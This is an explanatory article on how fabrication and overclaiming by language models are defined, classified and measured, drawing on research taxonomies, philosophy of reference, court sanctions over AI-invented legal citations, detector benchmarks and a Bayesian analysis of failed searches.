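# Fabrication and overclaiming by language models

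## How a model's statements are checked, and the names given to their faults

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes fabricate and sometimes overclaim. Fabrication is presenting something made up as real, such as a nonexistent book or court case. Overclaiming is making a claim sound broader, stronger or more widely agreed on than the evidence supports, such as turning a result from one small trial into a rule for all patients. Most writers call both faults "hallucination", a term they also use for plain mistakes about dates and names.

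A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to a prompt $q$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid q,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model until these probabilities fit a very large body of human writing. Huang, Yu and colleagues call the result a "completion machine" in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Later stages use example answers and human ratings to shift the probabilities, but the model still generates text by the same procedure. No term in the product of these probabilities represents truth. If the training text repeats a fact thousands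 of times, the likeliest continuation will usually be true. When the training text contains almost nothing on a subject, the model can still produce a likely continuation in equally grammatical and assured prose, so readers can infer very little from a sentence's fluency about whether there is information behind it.

### Claims, reference sources and verdicts

Checking an answer starts with splitting it into claims, which are statements that can be judged one at a time. An example is "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size," from the material that Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) gave to human annotators in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* Much of an ordinary answer is greetings, advice or vague praise, which contain no claims. Separating claims from the rest is hard even for specialists. In the same study, two annotators with relevant expertise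 in each of five fields struggled to agree on which statements were scientifically worth checking.

Splitting an answer into separate statements also removes context. "It opened two years later" cannot be checked without the sentence before it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, concluded that judging statements in isolation could lead to wrong verdicts, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4 extract the factual statements from an answer and judge them together. GPT-4 marked each statement true, false or unknown. Human annotators reviewed the answers to 1,000 questions, and their judgements matched GPT-4's in 91.5 to 94.7 percent of cases, depending on the subject. GPT-4 consulted no documents and relied on what it had learned in training, which is risky when the purpose is to catch the errors of similar models.

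Checking a claim requires choosing a reference source to compare it with, which can be the user's prompt, a document the user supplied, the model's training data, an encyclopedia, an official register or the open web. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) took "world knowledge" to mean the web documents that a search algorithm ranked most relevant to the statement. The verdict is then that the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

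A verdict on a claim holds only relative to the source used to check it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an automatic verifier that compared a model's answers with a collection of European heart-disease guidelines. The verifier refuted 606 claims, counting repeats, and the researchers then audited all of them. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines, so reporting every refutation as a hallucination would have more than doubled the true number. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the verifier had misjudged them. In 50 cases, the claim was correct according to an outside source and the guidelines did not directly contradict it. The remaining 37 were due to mismatched versions.

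Two checkers that use different sources can also disagree about the same text. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts with two existing tools. One compared the claims with the full text of a survey or encyclopedia article on the concept, the other with recent Google results. Across six models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference in sources, though the tools' different scoring formulas may also contribute. The sources clearly differed in quality. For the arts and humanities, the second tool drew more of its evidence from Facebook than from any other website. Large knowledge bases raise a similar concern. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that nobody can guarantee their accuracy and that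 they are too big to inspect by hand.

The third verdict, neither supported nor contradicted, is the one most often mishandled. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of models produced 85,022 claims. Of these, 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were counted as hallucinations, and 2,189 could not be verified for lack of evidence. The fault rate is 6.5 percent if only the hallucinations count as faults and 9.1 percent if the unverifiable claims count too. Li and colleagues used the more lenient policy and counted only false statements. Either policy is defensible, but a published rate means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

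### What "hallucination" covers

In psychology, a hallucination is the perception of something that is absent. Researchers in language processing borrowed the word loosely for output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text. Systems at the time nearly always had a source text because they were built to summarise articles or translate sentences. The older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations therefore relies on that text. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with it, and an extrinsic hallucination cannot be verified from it.

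In an example from Huang and colleagues, a paragraph places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but a summary places it in central Africa's mountain ranges. The summary contradicts its source, which is called an intrinsic hallucination. If a summary added the river's length, which the paragraph doesn't give, that would be an extrinsic hallucination, even if the figure were right. "Extrinsic" therefore didn't originally mean "false", though later writers sometimes use it that way.

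The split works badly for chatbots. A user who asks who first landed on the Moon supplies no source text, so any factual answer, right or wrong, goes beyond the prompt. Huang and colleagues responded by dividing hallucinations into two other groups. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, from material the user provided, or from the answer's own logic. For example, if a model is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and replies that the capital of France is Paris, the reply is true but counts as a faithfulness hallucination because it doesn't follow the instruction.

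The older split is still used alongside the newer one, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats both as core distinctions. Their categories overlap but don't match exactly. The Nile summary with the mountain ranges is an intrinsic error under the older split and a faithfulness error under the newer one, while an unsupported addition to a summary may still be factually true.

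These definitions leave much undecided, so researchers who label answers by hand have to turn them into rules. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark, classes an answer that contradicts verified sources as a factual hallucination and an answer that misreads the question as a faithfulness hallucination. It classes a wrong answer given with hesitation as only an error, since the model did not present it as fact. Another rule counts an answer with a phrase like "many people believe" as a factual hallucination. This rule catches vague appeals to agreement that a true-or-false check would miss, though it seems harsh because such statements can be true.

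Researchers have not settled whether an error expressed with uncertainty counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) also finds no settled definition in the field. It defines a hallucination as an unhedged statement that a competent human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified, so a guess marked as a guess does not count.

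### How overclaiming entered the taxonomy

Fabrication and overclaiming both belong to the factuality group, and the revised version of Huang and colleagues' survey gives the fullest breakdown of that group. It has two branches. One is factual contradiction, in which real-world evidence contradicts the claim. The mistake may be in an entity (the person or thing named) or in a relation (the link between two entities). For example, "Yuri Gagarin was the first person to land on the Moon" has an entity error, because it should name Neil Armstrong.

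In an example from the survey by Huang and colleagues, a model is asked who is credited with the invention of the light bulb and names Thomas Edison. The survey uses the answer to illustrate a falsehood that a model picks up because its training text repeats it. Edison and the light bulb both exist, but the relation between them is wrong, because he improved the design and was not its sole inventor. However, the question was who is *credited*, and Edison is, so the answer is defensible as worded. It becomes an error only when the checker restates it as "Edison invented the light bulb". A verdict can therefore depend on how a claim is worded when the answer is split into claims, before the checker looks at any evidence.

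The second branch is factual fabrication, which Huang and colleagues divide into unverifiability and overclaim. One answer about the Eiffel Tower illustrates both. It includes the claim that the tower's construction led to the extinction of the Parisian tiger. The survey lists this under unverifiability because no such species ever existed, so no biological or historical record can confirm the claim. Another claim is that the construction is widely recognised for having sparked the global green architecture movement. Green architecture is real, but the survey lists this claim as an overclaim because the link to the tower lacks both broad consensus and substantial evidence.

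Placing these two statements on the same branch is odd. The tiger is invented, while the architecture claim exaggerates the connection between two real things, and a checker could test it by reading what historians of architecture write. A reader told only that the answer contained "fabrication" would not know whether the model had invented something or exaggerated a real connection.

The survey added its overclaim category after the first version, from November 2023, which divides factuality hallucinations only into "factual inconsistency" and "factual fabrication". Its example of fabrication, an answer about unicorns roaming the plains of Atlantis around 10,000 BC, is invented but does not exaggerate a finding. In January 2024 Li and colleagues listed "overclaim hallucination" among six types, for statements beyond the scale of what is known, and cited a 2023 work by Schlichtkrull and colleagues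 for the idea. Mishra and colleagues, whose paper dates from the same month, label expressions that "lack universal validity" as "subjective", such as the sentence that Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world.

Huang and colleagues' revised version must date from after July 2024, because it mentions President Biden's withdrawal from the election that month. It defines overclaims as claims that "lack universal validity due to subjective biases". Li and colleagues used the same label, and the definition is very close to Mishra and colleagues' wording, so some borrowing seems likely. The revision combined two faults that had been separate, overstated empirical claims and opinions presented as facts. This version was published in a journal issue that *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) dates to January 2025.

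Later work classifies overclaiming in different ways. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) repeats the six types of Li and colleagues, including overclaim. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) doesn't use the term but, like Huang and colleagues, places exaggerated and overgeneralised output under fabrication. Abu Ahmad and colleagues treat overclaiming as distinct from unverifiability and measure it separately, while noting that its definitions vary between authors.

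Other researchers use different names for this fault. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for errors in scientific peer reviews, labels it "Hyperbole". In one of its cases, a paper reported the best results to date on three named benchmarks, and the review extended this to every benchmark in the paper. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) sorts the errors that automatic detectors missed. It has separate labels for overgeneralisation and for subjective language, such as an unsupported "cozy" or "popular", which the revised survey had combined. Because the names vary, a search for "overclaim" will miss a good part of the relevant evidence.

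Other classifications have no obvious place for exaggeration. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines factual hallucination as output that contradicts true statements or presents unverifiable information as fact, so an exaggeration counts only if it is false or uncheckable. *HAD* (2025) divides fabrication by whether the output introduces a made-up entity, a distinction that does not apply to an inflated claim about a real drug. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts hallucinations by the stage at which they originate (data, training or use) rather than by the kind of claim.

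Kim and colleagues sort a model's wrong answers by whether any rewording of the question, or any change to the instructions or sampling settings, gets the model to answer correctly. Their test requires a question with a known correct answer. "Who is the best soccer player in the world?" has no correct answer, so the test cannot classify a model that states "Messi" as fact.

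## Fabrication and factual error

A model that gives Lionel Messi's date of birth as 12 June 1987 makes a factual error, because he was born on 24 June. A model that says he is famous for his "airplane kick" is fabricating, because there is no such kick. Mishra and colleagues use these examples to illustrate different types of hallucination. Both leave the reader with a false belief about Messi, but only the wrong date has a correct answer that could replace it.

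Researchers have drawn the line between fabrication and factual error with three tests, often without separating them. The existence test is whether the thing a claim describes exists. The repair test is whether a small edit would make the sentence true or an editor would have to delete it. The evidence test is whether some record contradicts the claim or there is no record of the matter at all. All three tests classify the birthday as a factual error and the kick as a fabrication. Messi exists, changing 12 to 24 corrects the sentence, and public records contradict the original. The kick does not exist, an editor has no correct kick to substitute, and no record mentions it. For many other claims, the tests give different results.

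### Where the tests disagree

Huang and colleagues list the claim about the extinct "Parisian tiger" as unverifiable, but a zoologist would call it false. Tigers are large and conspicuous, and naturalists have documented their range, which has never included France in recorded history. Both sides agree about the animal but disagree over whether a species' absence from a thorough record contradicts a claim about it. A failed search is stronger evidence of non-existence when the record is more complete, and the record of large mammals around nineteenth-century Paris is about as complete as such records get.

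Philosophers had this argument long before language models existed. Bertrand Russell, in "On Denoting" (1905), took the sentence "The present King of France is bald" and argued that it contains three claims: France has a king, it has only one, and he is bald. With $K$ for "is King of France" and $B$ for "is bald", the sentence becomes

$$\exists x\,\bigl(K(x)\wedge\forall y\,(K(y)\rightarrow y=x)\wedge B(x)\bigr)$$

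Nothing satisfies $K$, so the whole sentence is false. If $K$ means "is a species of Parisian tiger" and $B$ means "died out", the zoologist's verdict follows in the same way.

P. F. Strawson disagreed in "On Referring" (1950). On his account, a speaker who uses the sentence about the king presupposes that France has one, rather than asserting it, and tries to say something about him. If there is no king, the attempt fails, and the question of whether the statement is true or false does not arise. "The Parisian tiger died out" would then be neither true nor false, which looks like Huang and colleagues' verdict.

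The reasons differ, though. Another of Mishra and colleagues' examples is the claim that Messi enjoys singing to his family when he is free. On Strawson's view, that claim is either true or false, and Messi's family know which, even though outsiders can't check. With the tiger there is nothing to know, even for somebody who lived in Paris in 1889. Strawson's view therefore offers some support for a third verdict on fabrications, but none for putting them in the same category as private facts, as Huang and colleagues do. Their category covers both statements about things that don't exist and statements that the available sources can't settle.

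Negation makes Strawson's view somewhat appealing. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Adding "did not" makes the sentence true. But "The Parisian tiger did not die out" sounds as though the animal still exists. Russell's answer was that the "not" is ambiguous. The sentence can mean "There is no Parisian tiger that died out", which is true, or "There is a Parisian tiger, and it did not die out", which is false. On either theory, someone correcting the model has to state that the invented thing does not exist, not just deny what the model wrote about it.

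Strawson later allowed, in "Identifying Reference and Truth-Values" (1964), that a sentence mainly about something real can be false even if it mentions something that doesn't exist. "The King of France visited the exhibition yesterday" is false, for example, because the exhibition exists and no such person visited it. The model's original claim was mainly about the effects of building the Eiffel Tower and mentioned the tiger only at the end, so it is false on this view too. That makes "false" the better verdict on the tiger. The choice of verdict matters in practice because an evaluation that counts only contradicted claims as hallucinations will miss every fabrication that its checker has marked unverifiable.

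The repair test has a different weakness. An editor who may choose any replacement can make almost any false sentence true. Mishra and colleagues' example of a sentence beyond repair is "Messi was never captain for Argentina football team", but deleting "never" repairs it. Replacing "airplane kick" with "left foot" also makes that sentence true. The test only works if the replacement has to answer the same question as the original. "When was Messi born?" has one right answer, which the model got wrong, so supplying the right date is a correction. "Left foot" is a new claim, because there is no question about Messi to which "airplane kick" is a nearly right answer.

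To distinguish fabrication from factual error, a checker has to apply the existence test to the things a claim introduces, such as people, books, species and quotations, and not to the state of affairs it describes. Otherwise every error would count as a fabrication. A model that gave Messi's date of birth as 12 June, for example, could be said to have invented an event, because he was not born on that day.

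Events are still hard to classify. Suppose a model writes that Messi swam the English Channel in 2014. Messi and the Channel exist, but the swim never happened, so an editor has no correct date or distance to supply. The claim looks like a fictional attribution, meaning made-up information about a real person, and it belongs with the fabrications. The existence test is still the best definition of the three, provided the checker applies it to everything the claim introduces and not only to its grammatical subject. Asking for a correct answer to the same question helps with doubtful cases like the swim. The evidence test is better suited to judging how sure the checker can be.

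### Six types and how common they were

Mishra and colleagues' classification draws on all three tests. Three of its types cover statements that evidence from the web contradicts. A statement is an entity error if changing one entity would make it true, a relation error if the fault is in a verb, preposition or adjective, and a contradictory sentence if editing a phrase would not correct it. The other three types cover statements they consider unverifiable in a broad sense. Invented statements contain an entity that does not exist, subjective statements express opinions about things that do exist, and statements that are unverifiable in a narrow sense make factual claims that no retrieved evidence supports or contradicts. Mishra and colleagues would edit entity and relation errors and remove the other four types.

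| Type | Example | Remedy | Share of ChatGPT's errors | Share of Llama2-Chat 70B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Messi was born on June 12, 1987 | Edit | 42.7% | 55.7% |
| Relation | Messi acquired PSG (the club acquired him) | Edit | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Contradictory sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | Remove | 18.9% | 19.9% |
| Invented | Messi is known for his airplane kick | Remove | 14.2% | 9.5% |
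| Subjective | Messi is the best soccer player in the world | Remove | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | Messi enjoys singing to his family | Remove | 9.6% | 6.3% |

The shares come from answers to 200 information-seeking prompts. ChatGPT's share for contradictory sentences is 100 percent minus the other five shares. Mishra and colleagues trained 20 students to label the answers, and two students labeled each one. They found at least one error in 59.8 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 64.9 percent of those from Llama2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta. Invented, subjective and unverifiable statements together made up 33.7 percent of ChatGPT's errors and 21.6 percent of Llama's. The rest were contradicted claims, which were about twice as common as those three types combined for ChatGPT and more than three times as common for Llama. Both models date from 2023, and the proportions may be quite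 different in current models.

The paper also gives numbers that conflict with the table above. Its introduction says types such as unverifiable sentences make up over 60 percent of hallucinations, and in an appendix table, invented, subjective and unverifiable statements add up to 63.5 percent, with invented ones at only 3 percent. The figures in the table above are safer to use because they fit the breakdown in the main text, where entity errors account for 48.3 percent of all detected errors and invented statements for 14.1 percent.

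In a footnote, Mishra and colleagues address the boundary that caused problems for Huang and colleagues' scheme. They call invented and unverifiable statements "highly related" and separate them by whether a checker can verify that some core entity or subject does not exist. By this rule, the statement about the Parisian tiger is invented and the one about Messi's singing is unverifiable. The rule is sensible and follows the existence test, but it is demanding for the annotators, who worked from Wikipedia and the first page of Google results and had to decide when failing to find something meant that it didn't exist.

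Mishra and colleagues report that the student annotators' agreement was 75.1 percent on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3 percent on its exact type, which they describe as high. They also mention Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so it is unclear whether the figures are plain percentages or kappas. If they are plain percentages, two trained annotators disagreed about the type roughly two times in five. The small gap between ChatGPT's invented and unverifiable shares (14.2 and 9.6 percent) could then come partly from how the students applied the labels.

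In one annotated answer, a model listed Afghanistan's secondary cricket grounds. The annotators marked the "Mis Ainak Cricket Ground" and the "Bost University Cricket Ground" as invented. They marked a third entry, the "Kandahar Cricket Stadium", as a contradictory sentence, presumably because Kandahar does have a cricket stadium. The three entries have the same form, and a reader could not predict the labels from their wording.

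Deng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PFME*, criticised the classification as subjective and lacking standardised criteria, especially for the invented, subjective and unverifiable types. They replaced it with a decision tree. The checker first asks whether factual evidence contradicts the statement. If it does, and changing a small part would fix the statement, the checker labels it an entity or relation error; otherwise, it is a contradictory sentence. If there is no relevant evidence, the checker sorts the statement into one of the three disputed types.

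The order of these questions is clear enough, but it puts invented statements among the claims that evidence can neither support nor refute. In Mishra and colleagues' footnote, by contrast, a statement counts as invented only if somebody can show that the thing does not exist. Deng and colleagues' own description of the type also includes claims that violate historical facts or the laws of physics, which evidence does contradict. Their examples raise the repair problem again. They treat "Italo Calvino was a football player" as fixable by changing "football player" to "novelist", but they treat the claim that he is widely considered the greatest of all time in basketball as needing complete reconstruction. Changing "basketball" to "Italian fiction" would turn that claim into an arguable opinion without any reconstruction.

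Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, made the same complaint as Deng and colleagues and merged the three disputed types into a single "unverifiable" class. Their system checks answers about company finances against a supplied document. Merging the types makes sense for an editor who will cut all three anyway, but a reader who sees the label can't tell whether the system flagged an invented subsidiary, an opinion about the management or a plan that the company hasn't announced.

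### A judge's definition

Courts have also had to distinguish fabrication from factual error, because lawyers keep filing documents with citations that an AI system made up. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026), Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein of the federal court for the Southern District of New York ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over two such filings. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, published long excerpts from his opinion in *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*.

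Gorenstein counted a citation as fabricated if nobody could locate a case of that name, or if the case was not where the lawyer said it was and also had nothing to do with the point she cited it for. He excluded real, supportive cases cited with the wrong volume or page number, and citations that were correct except for the case name. He also excluded cases on the right topic whose holding (the legal rule the court decided on) the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations "grossly misleading" and said they might deserve sanctions.

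A wrong page number is an entity error in Mishra and colleagues' terms, and changing the number fixes it. The definition includes a case that turns up in the wrong place and is irrelevant. Checking only whether the case exists would not catch this, since there is a case with that name. Case names usually consist of two parties' names, often common surnames, so an invented "Smith v. Jones" is bound to match a real case. When both the location and the subject are wrong, the name most likely matched by accident and the citation was not based on a real case. Gorenstein drew that conclusion, writing that such citations were "completely made up".

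Gorenstein's definition depends on where a citation came from. He needed this because the lawyer never explained how the citations got into her filings. He reasoned that the only plausible sources were a person who had deliberately invented them or an AI system. The lawyer denied having any human help, so he found that she had used an AI program and failed to check its output. This inference would have failed if his definition had included wrong page numbers, because lawyers have always made those mistakes without AI. A mischaracterised holding is weak evidence of AI use for the same reason.

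Others in the legal world use the words more widely. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* counts misrepresented holdings of real cases as "hallucinations", along with citations to cases that don't exist. In *Gardner v. Combs*, another sanctions ruling, Gordon (2025) dealt with a citation to a nonexistent case, "United States v. Masha", that included a volume, page, court and year. He listed "fabricated legal propositions" as a separate fault. The wider usage suits a warning to lawyers, who need to check holdings as carefully as case names. Gorenstein's narrower usage is better for measuring fabrication, because a misdescribed holding has a correct description that the lawyer could have given.

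### Authors, quotations and merged people

Deng and colleagues label as invented the claim that Calvino wrote a novel called *Iron Hammer and Water*. The model made up the book, but a checker who looks only at the grammatical subject will find that Calvino was real and treat the claim as an error about a real writer. There is no correct title to replace the invented one, and Calvino's bibliography can show only that he wrote other books. *HAD*, which has separate types for fabricated entities and fictional attributions, would class the claim as a fabricated entity because it introduces a new thing.

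If a model credits a real book to the wrong author, it has made a factual error rather than a fabrication. "Calvino wrote *The Name of the Rose*" is an example, since Umberto Eco wrote that novel. Generic titles make the two harder to tell apart. If a model credits a minor poet with a *Collected Letters* that was never published, a search will find dozens of books with that title, none of them his. Gorenstein's approach also works well here, so a matching title counts for little if everything else about the book is wrong.

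Some invented quotations are attributed to real court cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania dealt with one in a 2025 lawsuit, after opposing lawyers pointed out that a quotation in a filing did not appear in the cited opinion. In *HAD*'s scheme this is a fictional attribution, a type that explicitly includes quotes. Gorenstein's definition concerns only whether the cited case is real and relevant, so it would not cover the invented quotation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known sanctions ruling from 2023, lawyers had submitted fake quotations from nonexistent judicial opinions, so showing that the opinions were fake also showed that the quotations were.

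*HAD* defines a fictional attribution as something that reliable sources can neither directly confirm nor disprove. That definition covers a remark that a judge supposedly made over dinner, but not an invented quotation from a published opinion, because anyone can search the opinion's fixed text and show that the quotation isn't there. The quotation is still a fabrication. This is the clearest case for keeping the evidence test out of the definition, since how easily someone can disprove a quotation doesn't affect whether it was made up.

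Models also merge different people into one. For example, a model might write a biography of a Michael Jordan who won six NBA championships and is a Berkeley professor known for his work on machine learning. These are two different men, and on Russell's analysis a description that combines their careers picks out nobody. Yet the model made nothing up, because each half of the biography is true of one of them. *HAD* counts confusion between individuals as a factual inference error and not as fabrication, which seems right. The biography can be corrected by assigning each claim to the right man.

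Checking claims one at a time can miss the error when a biography merges two people with the same name. Sources support both "Michael Jordan won six NBA championships" and "Michael Jordan is a professor at Berkeley", but these are different men. The biography implies that they are the same man without stating it, so there may be no separate claim for the checker to reject.

### Whether detectors find one fault more easily

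*HAD* reports a large difference in how well a detection system handles fabrication and factual error, which suggests that the distinction is more than a matter of labels. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to read a question and an answer, decide whether the answer contained a hallucination, and name its type. Four of their eleven types concern facts about the world. In a factual recall error, the model gets a single fact wrong, such as naming Barcelona as Messi's current club. In a factual inference error, it confuses or misinterprets several facts. The other two types are the fabricated entity and the fictional attribution.

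They scored the detector on each type with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of the real cases that it found:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply it by 100. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case. For fabricated entities, precision was 90.2 percent and recall was 74.3 percent, which gives an F1 of 81.5. The counts below follow from the published precision, recall and sample sizes.

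| Type | Cases in the test | Found and correctly labelled | Wrong flags | F1 | F1 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | 74 | 55 | 6 | 81.5 | 98.0 |
| Fictional attribution | 67 | 37 | 1 | 70.5 | 87.9 |
| Factual recall error | 66 | 21 | 30 | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Factual inference error | 54 | 9 | 4 | 26.9 | 52.2 |

The last column is from a second run, in which the researchers gave the detector relevant text from Wikipedia. With this text, the detector scored almost perfectly on fabricated entities but barely improved on single wrong facts. This may be because a retrieved passage helps with a wrong date only if it gives the correct one, while almost any good passage on the subject will omit an invented entity. The researchers attribute the low scores for factual errors mainly to the detector's limited background knowledge, which led it to mark many of them as correct.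 The detector also confused the two kinds of factual error, and each such mistake lowers both scores.

The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the main gap. Recall was 55 of 74 for fabricated entities (95 percent confidence interval about 63 to 83 percent) and 9 of 54 for factual inference errors (about 9 to 29 percent). The samples are too small to tell us much about finer comparisons, such as the one between the two kinds of factual error.

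A bigger problem is that no model made these errors while trying to answer a question. The researchers took correct answers, had OpenAI's GPT-4o insert one error of a chosen type into each, then checked and edited the results. When GPT-4o had to invent an explanation for the turquoise water of tropical seas, it came up with the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater network of crystals. That is less plausible than the "Bost University Cricket Ground", which a model produced while trying to be helpful. The detector had also trained on about 9,000 GPT-4o insertions for each type of factual error, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn what GPT-4o's inventions look like.

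Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with another synthetic dataset, which Mishra and colleagues had built by having OpenAI models insert errors into passages based mostly on Wikipedia. Tan and colleagues trained Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on this data, and it scored an F1 of 93.6 on invented statements and 54.9 on entity errors, a gap of about 39 points. OpenAI's o3, tested without such training, scored 72.5 and 67.2, a gap of about 5 points. The smaller gap for o3 suggests that Phi-4's gap did not arise simply because invented statements are easier to spot.

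The trained Phi-4 did best on invented and unverifiable statements, scoring 93.6 and 90.3, possibly because of how Mishra and colleagues made the data. According to a footnote, GPT-4 inserted these two types, while ChatGPT inserted the contradictions and subjective statements. Phi-4 may have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing as well as the faults. Deng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested their decision tree on 500 examples from the same data, using a Llama model that they had not trained for the task, and it scored 34.9 on both invented statements and entity errors.

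The advantage reversed on text that models had produced in the ordinary way. Mishra and colleagues ran their own detector on the answers that the students had labelled. It scored 16.7 for invented statements and 54.5 for entity errors on ChatGPT's answers, and 52.2 and 57.3 on Llama2-Chat 70B's. Some of these scores do not match the precision and recall in the paper's appendix, which imply about 43 for entity errors in ChatGPT's answers, but the detector scored lower on invented statements for both models with either set of figures. Only a tenth of its "invented" flags on ChatGPT's text were correct.

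This is the more relevant result, since a detector is meant to catch what models write unprompted. It also agrees with Mishra and colleagues' explanation of why the two faults need different checks. One good reference is usually enough to catch and correct a wrong entity, but confirming that an entity is invented requires searching many sources, and their detector looked at only five documents.

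## Statements that cannot be verified

Li and colleagues apply the label "unverifiability" to two very different statements by models. One is an entry in a reading list on social cognitive theory, a book called *Cognitive Foundations of Social Behavior* by John L. Hayes and Paul J. Gendolla. Li and colleagues could find no information about it. The other is a claim that the World Health Organization (WHO) has said being overweight or obese increases the risk of kidney cancer.

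The book probably doesn't exist, but the statement about the WHO is easy to confirm. The WHO's fact sheet on obesity has named kidney cancer among the diseases that excess weight makes more likely. In 2016 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which is part of the WHO, concluded that avoiding excess body fat lowers the risk of the most common kidney cancer. The label is therefore wrong. The annotator may have been misled by the question, which asked whether ten percent of kidney cancers in the UK are due to excess weight. The model's reply doesn't address that figure, and an annotator who searched for the figure and the WHO together could easily have found nothing. Failing to answer the question is also a fault, but it doesn't affect whether the reply is true.

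### Why a check finds nothing

The label "unverifiable" means that a search failed to confirm a statement, but it doesn't explain why. The search about the book probably failed because there was nothing to find, while the search for the WHO statement missed a record that existed.

Other claims concern private matters, such as whether Messi sings at home, or things nobody wrote down. For example, nobody alive knows what a particular Parisian labourer ate on the day the Eiffel Tower opened. A model that names the meal might be right by luck, but it would have no basis for the claim. A reader can tell this without searching, by asking how anyone could have known.

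Claims about the future cannot yet be checked against a record. In 2026, no search can settle whether Brazil will win the 2030 World Cup. Philosophers have disagreed since Aristotle about whether such a sentence is already true or false, but a checker can wait for the result. Developers stop collecting a model's training data some months before users start asking it questions, so an event that was still in the future when collection stopped may have happened by the time a user asks about it. The user can then look it up.

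Finally, some sentences make no factual claim, so there is nothing to verify. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract statements from answers, they let it return "NO FACTS" for replies such as "I don't have enough knowledge to answer your question", which ended the check. A checker without that option has to search for evidence even for greetings and advice, and it labels them "not found", the same label it gives invented books.

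### One claim, four sources

The verdict on even an ordinary factual claim can depend on the source used to check it. For example, a model might write that Harwood & Lyle Ltd, a bookbinder in Leeds, ceased to exist as a company in 2011. The firm and the records in the table are invented.

| Reference source | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt, which includes a letter from the firm dated 2009 | No mention of a closure | Neither |
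| A general encyclopedia | No article on the firm | Neither |
| The open web | A business directory that lists the firm as trading | Contradicted |
| Companies House, the UK's official register of companies | An entry that gives 2011 as the year of dissolution | Supported |

The web result is wrong because nobody has updated the directory. A checker that stopped at this result would report a true claim as a hallucination. The register is the best of the four sources for this claim because its staff record dissolutions as part of their job.

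The register is also the only one of the four in which a missing entry would be strong evidence that a firm never existed. Encyclopedias leave out nearly all small firms, so the lack of an article is almost no evidence against Harwood & Lyle. UK law, however, requires every limited company to register. If Companies House had no record of a company under that name, past or present, the model had very likely made it up.

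### What a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this comparison exact. Let $E$ mean that an item exists and $M$ that a search for it misses. The probability that the item exists after a miss is

$$P(E\mid M)=\frac{P(M\mid E)\,P(E)}{P(M\mid E)\,P(E)+P(M\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)}$$

Suppose that 70 percent of the books that a model recommends on some subject exist, and that the search never finds a book that doesn't. Then $P(E)=0.7$ and $P(M\mid\text{not }E)=1$. If the search finds 95 percent of the existing books, it misses 5 percent of them, and

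$$P(E\mid M)=\frac{0.05\times0.7}{0.05\times0.7+1\times0.3}=\frac{0.035}{0.335}\approx0.10$$

If the search finds only 20 percent of the existing books, the result is

$$P(E\mid M)=\frac{0.80\times0.7}{0.80\times0.7+1\times0.3}=\frac{0.56}{0.86}\approx0.65$$

Both searches return "no results". After the good search, the book is probably invented, but the poor search only lowers the probability that the book exists from 70 to 65 percent.

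The starting probability matters as much as the search. If 95 percent of the model's recommendations exist, a book that the good search fails to find still has about a 49 percent chance of existing. As a model invents less, a larger share of the items that a checker can't find will be real, so the checker needs a better search to be equally confident that a missing item is invented. With the original 70 percent, a search would have to find about 99.6 percent of existing books to reduce the chance that a missing book exists to 1 percent.

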